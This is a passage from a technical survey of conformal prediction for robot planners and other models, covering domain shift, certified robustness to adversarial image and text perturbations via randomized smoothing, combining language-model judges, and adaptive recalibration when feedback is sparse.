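The guarantee still requires exchangeability. Wang and colleagues say that Layerwise CP doesn't restore validity under domain shift, and they claim only an empirical gain. They measured it by calibrating on exam questions from one discipline and testing on another, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with a version of SConU, Layerwise CP reduced the average miss rate from 14.4 to 11.9 per cent and the average set size from 2.17 to 1.80 answers.

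An improvement in both figures means that the new score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show that coverage met its target, because the comparison omits the target error rate. An 11.9 per cent miss rate would exceed a 10 per cent target but fall well within a 20 per cent one. Some pairs of disciplines may also have miss rates much higher than the average.

A planner could use this score only with access to the model's internal activity, which rules out many commercial models. The tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how the score would change if a household instruction were reworded.

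A score can be robust to shift without being useful. Random scores would keep their coverage under any shift, because the right option's score would have the same distribution in every kitchen, but they would make the robot ask for help almost constantly. A useful score has to respond to the scene and the instruction, so a shift can change its distribution.

Better scores bring a similar gain in robot navigation. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, trained a small neural network to choose how much room a robot should leave around obstacles, using features such as the width of a passage and the distance to the goal. In simulations with faulty sensing, including glass that the laser scanner missed and partly hidden obstacles, the robot succeeded in 91.5 per cent of runs, compared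 with 87.8 per cent for a fixed conformal margin. Its paths were 4.5 per cent longer than those of a planner without a margin, while the fixed margin made them 12.2 per cent longer. The method's coverage guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so a new kind of sensor fault could still invalidate it.

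## Can coverage be certified against an adversary?

Weights and allowances for shift account for changes in the mix of cases, but not for an adversary who picks the worst change for each input. Calibrating on the worst of a short list, such as ten rewordings, protects against an adversary who chooses from that list, but an image has far too many slightly altered versions to list. A certificate is a proof that coverage holds for every alteration within an assumed limit on how far the adversary can change each input.

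For images, the limit is usually a radius r. If x′ is the clean image and x̃ the altered one, the adversary may choose any x̃ with

‖x̃ − x′‖ ≤ r,

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. The adversary may also know the model and the threshold. The clean image must still come from the same source as the calibration images, so a certificate protects against tampering but not against a new kitchen.

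Ordinary conformal prediction falls far short of its coverage target under this threat. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) tested it on three photograph datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 possible labels (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), using the same nonconformity score as KnowNo and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Under attack, coverage fell to 27.3, 29.2 and 38.0 per cent respectively.

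The radius was 0.125 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image's 3,072 values alters each by about 0.002. A person would not notice this, since it is just over half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

### Averaging the score over noise

The remedy that Gendler and colleagues propose is randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and scores each option on each copy. Let m(x, y) be the average score of option y over all possible noise. The smoothed score is

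S(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(m(x, y)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Averaging helps because the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the altered image largely overlap. To see how far the adversary can raise the average, imagine the worst possible scoring function. It gives 1 on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change, and 0 on the other side. The average is then the probability that normal noise carries the image across the boundary. Moving the image by r brings the boundary r/σ standard deviations closer, so an average of m rises to

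Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ).

No other scoring function with the same average and values between 0 and 1 can increase more, so S can increase by at most r/σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a classifier's labels. It shows that, without further knowledge of the model, Gaussian noise certifies exactly the images within a certain radius.

The owner calibrates on clean images as usual, obtains a threshold τ for the smoothed scores, and raises it by r/σ. The proof is then short:

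S(x′, y′) ≤ τ ⇒ S(x̃, y′) ≤ τ + r/σ.

The left-hand side has a probability of at least 1 − ε by the ranking argument, so the right-hand side does too. Aolaritei and colleagues also add a constant to the threshold, but the owner has to choose it, whereas smoothing provides a constant with a proof.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, so r/σ = 0.5, and the threshold for the average score is 0.72. Since Φ⁻¹(0.72) is about 0.58, the raised threshold is Φ(1.08), or about 0.86. An option now needs an average confidence of only 0.14, instead of 0.28, to enter the prediction set. If the right option had an average confidence of 0.30 on the clean image, the adversary can lower it only to about 0.15, so the option stays in the set.

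With a cut-off of 0.14, the set can contain all five options, so the robot will ask more questions, including some about unaltered images. The set can't be empty, because at least one of the five confidences must be 0.20 or more.

A larger σ raises the threshold less but hides more of the image. The guarantee holds for any σ, and Gendler and colleagues found that twice the radius worked well. Setting σ equal to the radius would lower the cut-off in the example to about 0.06.

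In tests, RSCP kept coverage slightly above 90 per cent under attack. Smoothed scores with the ordinary threshold reached 86.8, 87.1 and 88.1 per cent on the three datasets, so raising the threshold accounted for only a small part of the recovered coverage. The smoothed methods also used classifiers trained on noisy images and faced a different attack, so it is hard to say how much the averaging itself contributed.

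### The gap in the guarantee

Software can't average over all possible noise, so it estimates m from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is invalid in practice because its proof relies on the true averages rather than estimates.

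Bounding each estimate separately works poorly because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. If each of 10,000 independent estimates has a 99.9 per cent chance of being within its bound, there is about a 1 in 22,000 chance that all of them are.

Yan and colleagues avoid this problem in a method called RSCP+ by treating the estimate itself as the score. The software draws fresh noise for every case in the same way, so the estimated scores are exchangeable and the ranking argument applies to them directly. Only the new case then needs an error bound, once for the clean image and once for the altered one. With n noisy copies, each bound is

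b = √(ln(1/η) / 2n),

and it fails with probability η. The owner calibrates at 1 − ε + 2η to allow for both possible failures. If τ is now the threshold for the estimated average score, an option passes when its own estimate is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ) + b.

This repair can make the sets useless. With 256 copies and η = 0.001, b is about 0.116. In the example, the threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.836, then to 0.930 to account for the adversary, and finally to 1.046. No score exceeds 1, so every option passes and the robot always asks. With 4,096 copies, b is 0.029 and the cut-off is a usable 0.09.

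The same thing happened in the experiments, where every RSCP+ set built with the original scores and 256 copies contained all 10, 100 or 1,000 labels. Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores by ranking them against 500 extra held-out cases and applying a steep S-shaped curve. The curve leaves few scores near the threshold, so raising the threshold lets in fewer wrong labels. Reshaping reduced the average CIFAR-10 set to 2.3 labels, or 1.8 with 4,096 copies. On CIFAR-100, the average was 18.3 with further classifier training. On ImageNet it was 59, which also required a sharper error bound when the score was KnowNo's kind.

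### Certifying with fewer model calls

Each noisy copy requires another run of the model, and later methods are designed to use each run more efficiently. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduces CAS, which obtains tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of just the average. BinCP, from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), uses a quantile of the noisy scores, which reduces the problem to bounding one yes-or-no probability.

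*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes VRCP, a method that uses verification software to bound the network's outputs over all images within the radius. VRCP needs no noise or extra held-out data, but the software must examine the network's weights and can handle only fairly simple networks and radii about a tenth as large as those the smoothing methods handle.

RCP1, the method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), certifies the probability of coverage instead of the individual scores. It adds noise only once to each calibration image and once to the new image, and otherwise follows the ordinary conformal procedure with a stricter calibration level.

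To find this level, fix a clean image and a threshold, and let p be the probability, over fresh noise, that the set contains the right label. By the same argument about a flat boundary, an adversary can lower this probability only to

h(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The value of p varies across images, but because h is convex, the average of h(p) is at least h evaluated at the average p. Conformal calibration controls that average p, so the owner calibrates at the level Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + r/σ). For 85 per cent coverage with r/σ = 0.5, this level is about 93.8 per cent.

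The table compares the methods. The set sizes are for CIFAR-10 with a 90 per cent target, σ = 0.25 and a radius of about 0.12. They come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Method | What the proof bounds | Model calls per decision | Set size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | average noisy score | 64–256 | – | proof ignores estimation error |
| RSCP+ | estimated average score | 256 | 10 labels, or 2.3 after reshaping | reshaping needs extra held-out cases |
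| CAS | distribution of noisy scores | about 10,000 | – | very slow |
| BinCP | quantile of noisy scores | about 200 | similar to CAS | still slow for large models |
| VRCP | range of network outputs | 1, plus verification | – | needs the weights; small radii only |
| RCP1 | probability of coverage | 1 | 2.6 labels | needs fresh noise; sets vary |

RCP1's speed matters when a person is waiting for a robot. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues removed the noise with a diffusion model and labelled the result with a large image classifier. RCP1 used one noisy copy of each image, which took about 0.03 seconds on a high-end processor. BinCP needed roughly 64 to 128 copies to produce prediction sets of similar size, and 128 copies took 4.3 seconds. RCP1 also produced smaller sets than verification-based methods at small radii, although its larger classifier may explain part of this.

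RCP1's guarantee is weaker in one respect than that of the earlier smoothing methods, which keep every label from the clean image's ordinary set in the altered image's robust set. RCP1's coverage holds only on average over the noise, and an adversary can break the guarantee if the software reuses its noise. RCP1's sets also vary more from draw to draw, so a robot might act after one look at the counter and ask a question after another look at the same scene.

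Protection against larger changes makes the sets bigger even when nobody attacks. With σ = 0.5 and a 90 per cent target on CIFAR-10, RCP1 covered 92.1 per cent of clean images with an average of 2.7 labels per set at a radius of 0.06, and 96.6 per cent with 3.7 labels at a radius of 0.25. At 0.75, every set contained all ten labels, probably because there was too little calibration data. That radius requires calibration at about 99.7 per cent, and a finite threshold at that level needs at least 369 calibration cases, but the experiment used about 205.

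### Fitting a certificate to a robot planner

RCP1 seems the easiest of these methods to adapt to KnowNo. KnowNo's candidate steps may differ between noisy copies of an image, so the software can't simply average their scores. RCP1 uses only one noisy copy, and its proof depends only on whether the prediction set for that copy contains a correct option. The proof could therefore treat the object detector, the prompt and the planner as a single model. Someone would have to label the options the planner writes for the noisy calibration images.

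The certificates also extend to whole tasks. With RSCP, each step's smoothed score can rise by at most r/σ, so the worst step's score can't rise by more than that either. With RCP1, altering T images by up to r each is equivalent to altering one long input by up to r√T, so protecting a four-step task requires certifying twice the radius needed for a single decision.

The added noise could itself confuse the planner. Some current models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, perform badly on low-quality images. Gendler and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, which a robot's owner can't do with most commercial models. The owner could use a diffusion model to clean the images first, but it might remove details the planner needs.

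More fundamentally, these radii are tiny compared with ordinary changes in a kitchen. If somebody moves a bowl and 5,000 pixels change by 0.3 in each of their three colour values, the distance between the two images is 0.3 × √15,000, or about 37, which is almost 150 times the ImageNet radius. Even if a lamp dims so slightly that every colour value in a 224 × 224 image falls by 0.01, the distance is 3.9. An image of a new room would be even further away. Pixel certificates are therefore useful against somebody who tampers with the camera feed, but they guarantee almost nothing when furniture is rearranged.

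One way around this is to measure changes on a more meaningful scale. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds the noise to the internal code of an image generator rather than to the pixels. If the generator has learned how lighting affects a scene, a small step in its code can represent a large change in brightness. The certificate covers only changes the generator can produce, so the owner needs examples of those changes in advance.

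### Certificates for words

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to the words of an instruction, because words don't vary continuously. Researchers instead limit which words an adversary may substitute. *S-GBT* (2026) allows a word to be replaced only by its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where a language model represents words as lists of numbers. An eight-word instruction with five substitutes for each word has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible versions, including the original. *S-GBT* aims to certify that a text classifier gives all of them the same label.

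Words that are close in an embedding space can have different meanings. "Top" and "bottom" can be neighbours because they appear in similar sentences, but swapping them sends the robot to a different drawer. A certificate that required the same action for both words would require the wrong action for one of them.

If the permitted synonyms form closed groups, a simpler option is for the software to replace "cyan" and "navy" with "blue" in every instruction, during both calibration and deployment, so that exchanging these words has no effect. But the robot then can't tell a navy bowl from a cyan one. Lists of nearest neighbours also don't usually form closed groups, since "dish" may be on the list for "bowl", and "plate" on the list for "dish" but not for "bowl".

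Smoothing methods for text use random edits as their noise. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly replaces words with synonyms, partly because other kinds of edit disrupt grammar and meaning. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods based on random word changes are hard to scale to large models. It also describes methods that certify language models against inserted text by randomly deleting words.

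Randomly deleting words is poorly suited to robot instructions. Suppose the software deletes each word with probability 0.9, and an adversary inserts one word. If the inserted word is deleted, the remaining text has the same distribution as it would without the attack. Coverage is therefore at least 0.9 times its previous level, so calibrating at 94.4 per cent would guarantee 85 per cent. With two inserted words, even calibrating at 100 per cent would guarantee only 81 per cent, because the probability that both are deleted is 0.9². Deleting nine words in ten also leaves less than one word, on average, of "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".

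Topic labels for news stories can withstand more disruption, because many words point to the same topic. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used a model that sorts news into four topics to compare a compute-intensive text certificate with ProxC, a low-compute substitute that checks one noisy copy of the text. Calibration limits how often ProxC approves a label that the adversary has changed, in this test to 5 per cent of cases on average. The table shows the share of texts that each method certified.

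| Permitted changes | Full certificate | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

ProxC certifies less than the full certificate, even though it allows the adversary only to insert tokens, while the full certificate allows any edits. Either method certifies few texts against five changes.

These text certificates guarantee that a label stays the same, which differs from conformal coverage because a planner that wrongly chooses the metal bowl for every version of an instruction is still stable. A robot could combine the two guarantees by acting without asking for help only if a certificate shows that it would take the same action for every instruction the adversary could have started from. Because these include the original instruction, the robot would make a mistake without asking only if it would have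 made the same mistake without the attack, which happens in at most a share ε of cases. With ProxC's extra 5 per cent and ε = 0.15, the limit would be 20 per cent. The adversary could still cause many unnecessary questions, and the sets shown to the person might lack the right option.

A limit on edits to the instruction also leaves the rest of the prompt unprotected. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that language models' coverage fell from 90 to 74 per cent when the surrounding context changed but the question stayed the same. A planner's prompt contains a scene description and sometimes messages from other robots, so a certificate would have to limit changes to those too.

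### When the robot's own plan causes the change

The same mathematics can protect against a change that the robot itself causes. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, and conformal calibration on observed walks gives a distance q such that the pedestrian stays within q of that path with a chosen probability. The car then plans a route that avoids everywhere within q of the predicted path. But if the new plan makes the car drive faster, the pedestrian may behave differently, and the observed walks then no longer represent the pedestrian's behavior.

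Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the change of plan as a bounded perturbation. They assume that small changes in the car's movements cause only proportionally small changes in the pedestrian's. There is then a constant B such that

largest change in the pedestrian's position ≤ B × largest change in the car's controls.

The nonconformity score is the pedestrian's greatest distance from the predicted path, so it can rise by at most the right-hand side. If q is valid for the old plan, q plus that amount is valid for the new one, just as RSCP adds r/σ. For example, if q is 1.2 metres, B is 2 and no control changes by more than 0.1, the car should allow 1.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.4 metres.

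The method starts with a cautious distance that the designer knows is safe, such as two metres. The car follows its plan repeatedly, and the method calibrates on how the pedestrian actually moves to set a new distance and plan. Each round has its own safety guarantee, whereas an earlier iterative method offered one only after the plans had stopped changing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give conditions under which the distances and plans converge, and they demonstrate the method on the car and a quadcopter.

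Every round needs new data. To make the guarantee hold for a particular calibration set, they calibrate at an error rate of

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of runs and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky set. With ε = 0.15, δ = 0.01 and 400 runs, the calibration level is 92.6 per cent. KnowNo's Beta formula needs only 89.0 per cent for the same promise. The simpler formula also requires at least 103 runs per round, compared with 29 for KnowNo's, so switching formulas would be an easy improvement.

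The constant B is harder to obtain, and it can grow quickly with the length of the plan. Suppose each unit of change in the controls moves the pedestrian by 0.1 metres at every time step. After 20 steps, B is 2. If earlier differences in position also grow by 10 per cent per step, B is 5.7. A real pedestrian may suddenly step back once a car exceeds a certain speed, in which case there may be no useful B.

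Household planners face a similar circular problem, because people may reword their requests in response to the robot's questions. The same approach here would be to change the confidence cut-off in small steps and recalibrate after each one. But nobody has a constant that links a change in the cut-off to a change in how people talk, so the formal guarantee wouldn't carry over. Methods that adjust the cut-off during operation don't need such a constant, but they provide a different kind of guarantee.

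### Combining several language-model judges

A robot's designer might try to resist manipulation by consulting several language models. Research on language-model judges, which grade texts on a scale such as 1 to 5, gives some idea of what this can achieve. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around a single judge's rating and measures uncertainty by the interval's width. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges.

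Liu's software takes a weighted average of the lower ends and another of the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, even if each judge's interval has one. The software therefore calibrates it again on separate cases, with the score

max(L − Y, Y − U),

where L and U are the ends of the averaged interval and Y is the human rating. It then widens the interval on both sides by the calibrated threshold. For example, if three equally weighted judges give the intervals 3–4, 2–4 and 3–5, the average is 2.67–4.33. A threshold of 0.5 widens it to 2.17–4.83.

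A robot could follow the same order by averaging the confidences of three planners and then calibrating the result. Liu's experiments used GPT-4o mini and two open models as judges, and the combined intervals mostly came close to 90 per cent coverage for summaries of news articles. The reasoning tests were harder, and each dataset had only about 200 examples, which left about 20 for the second calibration. By the Beta formula, coverage from a set that small has a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

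"Robust" in Liu's title refers to disagreement between judges, and the proof assumes that cases are drawn independently from one distribution. *CS-WCP* (2026) instead addresses uncertainty about how common different groups of cases will be in deployment. It recommends treating a large prediction set as a refusal to judge, much as KnowNo treats one as a reason to ask for help. Neither Liu's method nor CS-WCP limits what an adversary can do to the text the judges read.

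Averaging limits the damage if an adversary controls only one judge. If all the intervals must lie between 1 and 5, one of three equally weighted judges can move either end of the average by at most 4/3. An owner could widen the interval by this amount on each side, but the interval in the example would then run from 0.83 to 6.17 and include every possible rating. If the same misleading sentence fools all three judges, adding 4/3 to each side is not enough.

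## Can the robot recalibrate while it works?

Most of the remedies so far fix the threshold before the robot starts work, so somebody has to anticipate the shift. A robot that learns how its decisions turned out can instead adjust the threshold as it works, without knowing what has changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that keeps the long-run error rate near its target for any sequence of inputs. But the method does not guarantee the error rate for the next decision, and it needs feedback that a robot acting alone may never get.

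### How each outcome moves the threshold

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed error rate in the calibration formula with a working level εₜ. For decision t, the software takes the calibration score at level 1 − εₜ as the threshold. It then checks whether the prediction set contained a correct option and updates the level:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ).

ε is still the user's target, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0085, which lets more options into the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.0015. Three misses cancel out 17 hits, so the level has no net change only if 15 per cent of decisions are misses.

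The proof relies on the level staying close to the range from 0 to 1. If the level falls below 0, the software puts every option in the set, so the next decision can't be a miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next decision is a miss and the level falls. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Now add up all the updates. If the level starts at ε₁ and is ε′ after T decisions, then

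(misses / T) − ε = (ε₁ − ε′) / (γT).

Because ε′ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the error rate differs from the target by at most

[ max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ ] / (γT).

The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for reworded instructions, a rearranged kitchen, or an adversary who sees the current level and picks every input, as long as the robot learns the true outcome each time.

With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.15, the bound is 86/T, or 0.172 after 500 decisions and 0.017 after 5,000. Most of this allowance is for too few misses, because the level can fall by at most 0.16 from its starting point but can rise by up to 0.86. The number of misses can therefore exceed the target by at most 16 but fall below it by up to 86.

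| Decisions | Bound on the deviation | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.860 | 0% | 31.0% |
| 500 | 0.172 | 0% | 18.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 13.3% | 15.3% |

A robot that makes 50 decisions a day would need 100 days to reach the last row.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a 90 per cent coverage target and γ = 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90 per cent for all 12 stocks, varying about as much as chance alone would produce.

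They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 American counties for the 2020 presidential election, taking the counties from east to west, as on election night. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90 per cent. The worst-case bound would have allowed a deviation of six percentage points for 3,000 outcomes, so the method can do much better than its guarantee.

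### What a good average can hide

The bound limits how many misses occur, but not when they occur. Like the marginal guarantee, it allows all the misses to fall on one kind of order. If the robot fails every order that involves the stove but gets all the others right, and stove orders make up only a tenth of the total, the software makes the sets smaller.

A long run of easy instructions also makes the robot vulnerable. After 500 hits in a row, the working level in the example has risen from 0.15 to 0.90, and the prediction sets have become very small. If the instructions then become hard, the robot could miss 106 times in a row before the level falls below zero and every option enters the set. An adversary could produce this pattern by behaving well for ten days and then attacking.

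The long-run guarantee doesn't require a sensible planner. A program could ignore the scene, include every option in 85 per cent of decisions and none in the rest, and meet the target exactly. Adaptive conformal inference behaves much like this when the step size is very large. With γ = 10, a single update usually pushes the level far below 0 or above 1, so the sets alternate between including every option and including none. Yet the bound after 500 decisions is 0.002, compared with 0.172 for γ = 0.01, so a tight bound is a poor reason to choose a large step.

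The method does not guarantee coverage for any single decision. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out that guaranteeing coverage at a particular step without assumptions about the data would require infinite prediction intervals. For a planner, the equivalent is a set containing every option, so the robot would always ask. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls average coverage over the stream a weaker guarantee, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to recalibrate their self-driving car between episodes rather than during them.

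### Step sizes and control terms

A small step reacts slowly to a shift, while a large one makes the sets fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off under a model in which the environment moves randomly between states, each with its own ideal level. Their bound on the error at a single decision is smallest when

γ = √(2 × average change in the ideal level per decision).

If the ideal level moves by 0.00005 per decision on average, the best step is 0.01. With that step, the bound still allows a typical deviation of about ten percentage points at a single decision, even when the calibration scores otherwise fit every state perfectly. Owners don't know how fast the ideal level moves, so the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) adjusts the step size during operation.

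The choice of score also affects how stable coverage is. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the volatility errors by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more, because the new scores rose and fell with the market. A planner whose scores stay stable across rooms and speakers would need less correction.

Conformal PID control borrows its design from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. Its simplest part, quantile tracking, adjusts the score threshold directly instead of the error level:

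qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − ε).

With the earlier threshold of 0.72 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold to 0.7625, so the confidence cut-off falls from 0.28 to about 0.24. A hit raises the cut-off to 0.2875. Angelopoulos and colleagues favour this version partly because adaptive conformal inference can produce infinite intervals after a series of misses. This matters less for KnowNo because its largest possible set has five options.

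In their work on conformal policy learning, Huang and colleagues show that quantile tracking limits misses in every stretch of time, not just from the start. For scores between 0 and 1, the error rate over any W consecutive decisions is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (ηW).

With η = 0.05, the bound is 21 misses above the target number in any stretch of decisions. Over 500 decisions, this adds 4.2 percentage points to the target miss rate, but over 20 decisions the robot could miss every time and still be within the bound.

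The full controller adds two terms. The first, an integral term, depends on how far the running total of misses is above or below its target. It stays small while that gap is small and grows rapidly as the gap approaches a limit, which forces a correction. The other term comes from a second forecasting model, the scorecaster, which predicts the next threshold from past patterns. If a kitchen is dim every evening, a scorecaster could loosen the threshold before the evening's first miss. Long-run coverage holds however bad these forecasts are, as long as they stay within the same limits as the scores.

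Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the controller on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with an 80 per cent coverage target. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the forecast used by US health officials covered the true number only twice. The corrected version covered it seven times, which was still below the target. The scorecaster was trained on forecast errors from other states, and a fleet of household robots might pool their errors in the same way.

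Robots already use such methods to predict how people and obstacles will move. *CoCoNav* (2026) adapts the proportional and integral terms to navigation in crowds. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) first tests whether new scores still match the calibration data, and switches to adaptive updates only if they don't. These robots get feedback without extra work, because soon after predicting a pedestrian's path they observe where the pedestrian went.

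### When the robot never learns that it was wrong

A planner like KnowNo gets feedback mostly when it asks for help. If its prediction set contains two bowls, it asks the person to choose, and the answer shows whether the set included the right one. If the set contains only one bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking and may never find out that the person wanted the other.

Suppose the robot asks in 40 per cent of decisions, with a miss rate of 3 per cent, and acts alone in the other 60 per cent, with a miss rate of 23 per cent. Its overall miss rate is 15 per cent, which is the target. If the software updates only after questions, it measures a miss rate of 3 per cent and tightens the threshold. The robot then acts alone more often, makes more mistakes that it can't detect, and receives less feedback. Counting a lack of feedback as success would tighten the threshold faster.

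Several methods deal with a milder form of this problem, in which the software sees the right answer only if the prediction set contains it, as when somebody looks for a document in a list of search results. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents a method that requires independent draws from one distribution, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the idea to adversarial sequences. In this setting the software can at least detect that its set missed the right answer, which a robot that has acted on a wrong singleton can't do.

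Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, handle feedback that arrives only some of the time. If pₜ is the probability of feedback at decision t, their update after feedback is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (η/pₜ)(errₜ − ε),

and the threshold doesn't move otherwise. With a one-in-five chance of feedback, each observed outcome counts five times, so on average the threshold moves as it would with full feedback. For scores between 0 and 1, a constant step and a constant p, the bound on the deviation is

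(1 + η/p) / (ηT).

With η = 0.05 and p = 0.2, this is 0.050 after 500 decisions, only slightly worse than the 0.042 for full feedback. However, the proof averages over which outcomes the robot observes, so the bound applies to the expected error rate, and a particular run can do worse. With p = 0.2, the robot has an 11 per cent chance of observing none of ten consecutive misses.

Rare feedback also makes the threshold change sharply. In the example, one observed miss lowers the confidence cut-off from 0.28 to about 0.07. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they predicted Amazon's share price and revealed the true price only 10 per cent of the time. With a large step size, the weighted update produced much wider intervals than an unweighted one, but smaller steps kept the intervals narrow and coverage near its 90 per cent target.

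The method requires a known, positive probability of feedback, but KnowNo gets no feedback when it acts alone. Random checks would solve this. If the robot in the example also asked about a fifth of the decisions it would otherwise make alone, and gave those answers five times the weight, the observed miss rate would average out to the true 15 per cent. The help rate would rise from 40 to 52 per cent. Waiting for complaints wouldn't work as well, because people complain mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas the method assumes that feedback is no more likely after a miss than after a hit in the same situation.

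For tasks with several steps, the robot should choose whole tasks to check rather than individual steps. If it checked each step independently with a probability of 0.2, then in a task with three steps that it would take alone, it would see all three outcomes less than 1 per cent of the time. Updating after every step would control the miss rate per step, which can be much lower than the miss rate per task.

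### An expert who changes the method

Zhao and colleagues developed their update for robots that learn by copying a person. Their system, ConformalDAgger, uses this update to put an interval around each movement the robot predicts. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks the person to take over and later retrains on the person's movements. The shift they study most closely occurs when the person starts doing the task differently.

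In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal over 15 rounds of practice, and the goal moved in one of the middle rounds. A simulated expert took over when the robot asked for help, and also at random 20 per cent of the time. After the goal moved, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40 per cent and settled at 20 per cent, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100 per cent and settled at 40 per cent.

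A miss rate of 20 per cent is still twice the 10 per cent target that Zhao and colleagues set for the share-price and hardware tests. The software reset its thresholds at the start of every round, and each attempt lasted at most 100 time steps, so the long-run guarantee had little time to take effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

The benefit also depended on the kind of shift. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the other methods. The width that triggers a question needed tuning, because at the lowest setting the robot asked 70 to 80 per cent of the time even before the shift.

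A person showed a real robot arm how to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard, first with straight strokes and then with a zigzag. ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help after the switch than EnsembleDAgger did, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag. The interface prompted the person at random 20 per cent of the time, which guaranteed the feedback rate that the proof requires. A household robot's software could also prompt its user at random.

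Later work has varied both parts of the system. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge to the threshold updates while keeping the long-run coverage guarantee. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the takeover threshold according to how the expert behaves, because when the takeover happens affects what the robot can learn from it.

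### Either act or ask

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting even closer to the planner's problem. At each step, the software either outputs a prediction set and receives no feedback, or requests the right answer and outputs no set. The paper's method, OCPQ, makes these requests at random with probability 1/∛T, where T is the planned number of decisions. Each answer shows which of several candidate thresholds would have worked. The software then favours thresholds that tend to cover the right answer with small sets.

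If the user sets a coverage level β and there are M candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / ∛T.

With six thresholds and 5,000 decisions, the software asks for help about 6 per cent of the time, but the guaranteed coverage is 21.5 percentage points below β, or 63.5 per cent when β = 0.85. Reducing the shortfall to five points would take about 400,000 decisions, or about 22 years at 50 a day. The calculation understates a robot's performance because it counts every question as a miss, even though the person's answer prevents a mistake. A planner also gets extra feedback whenever it presents a set with several options.

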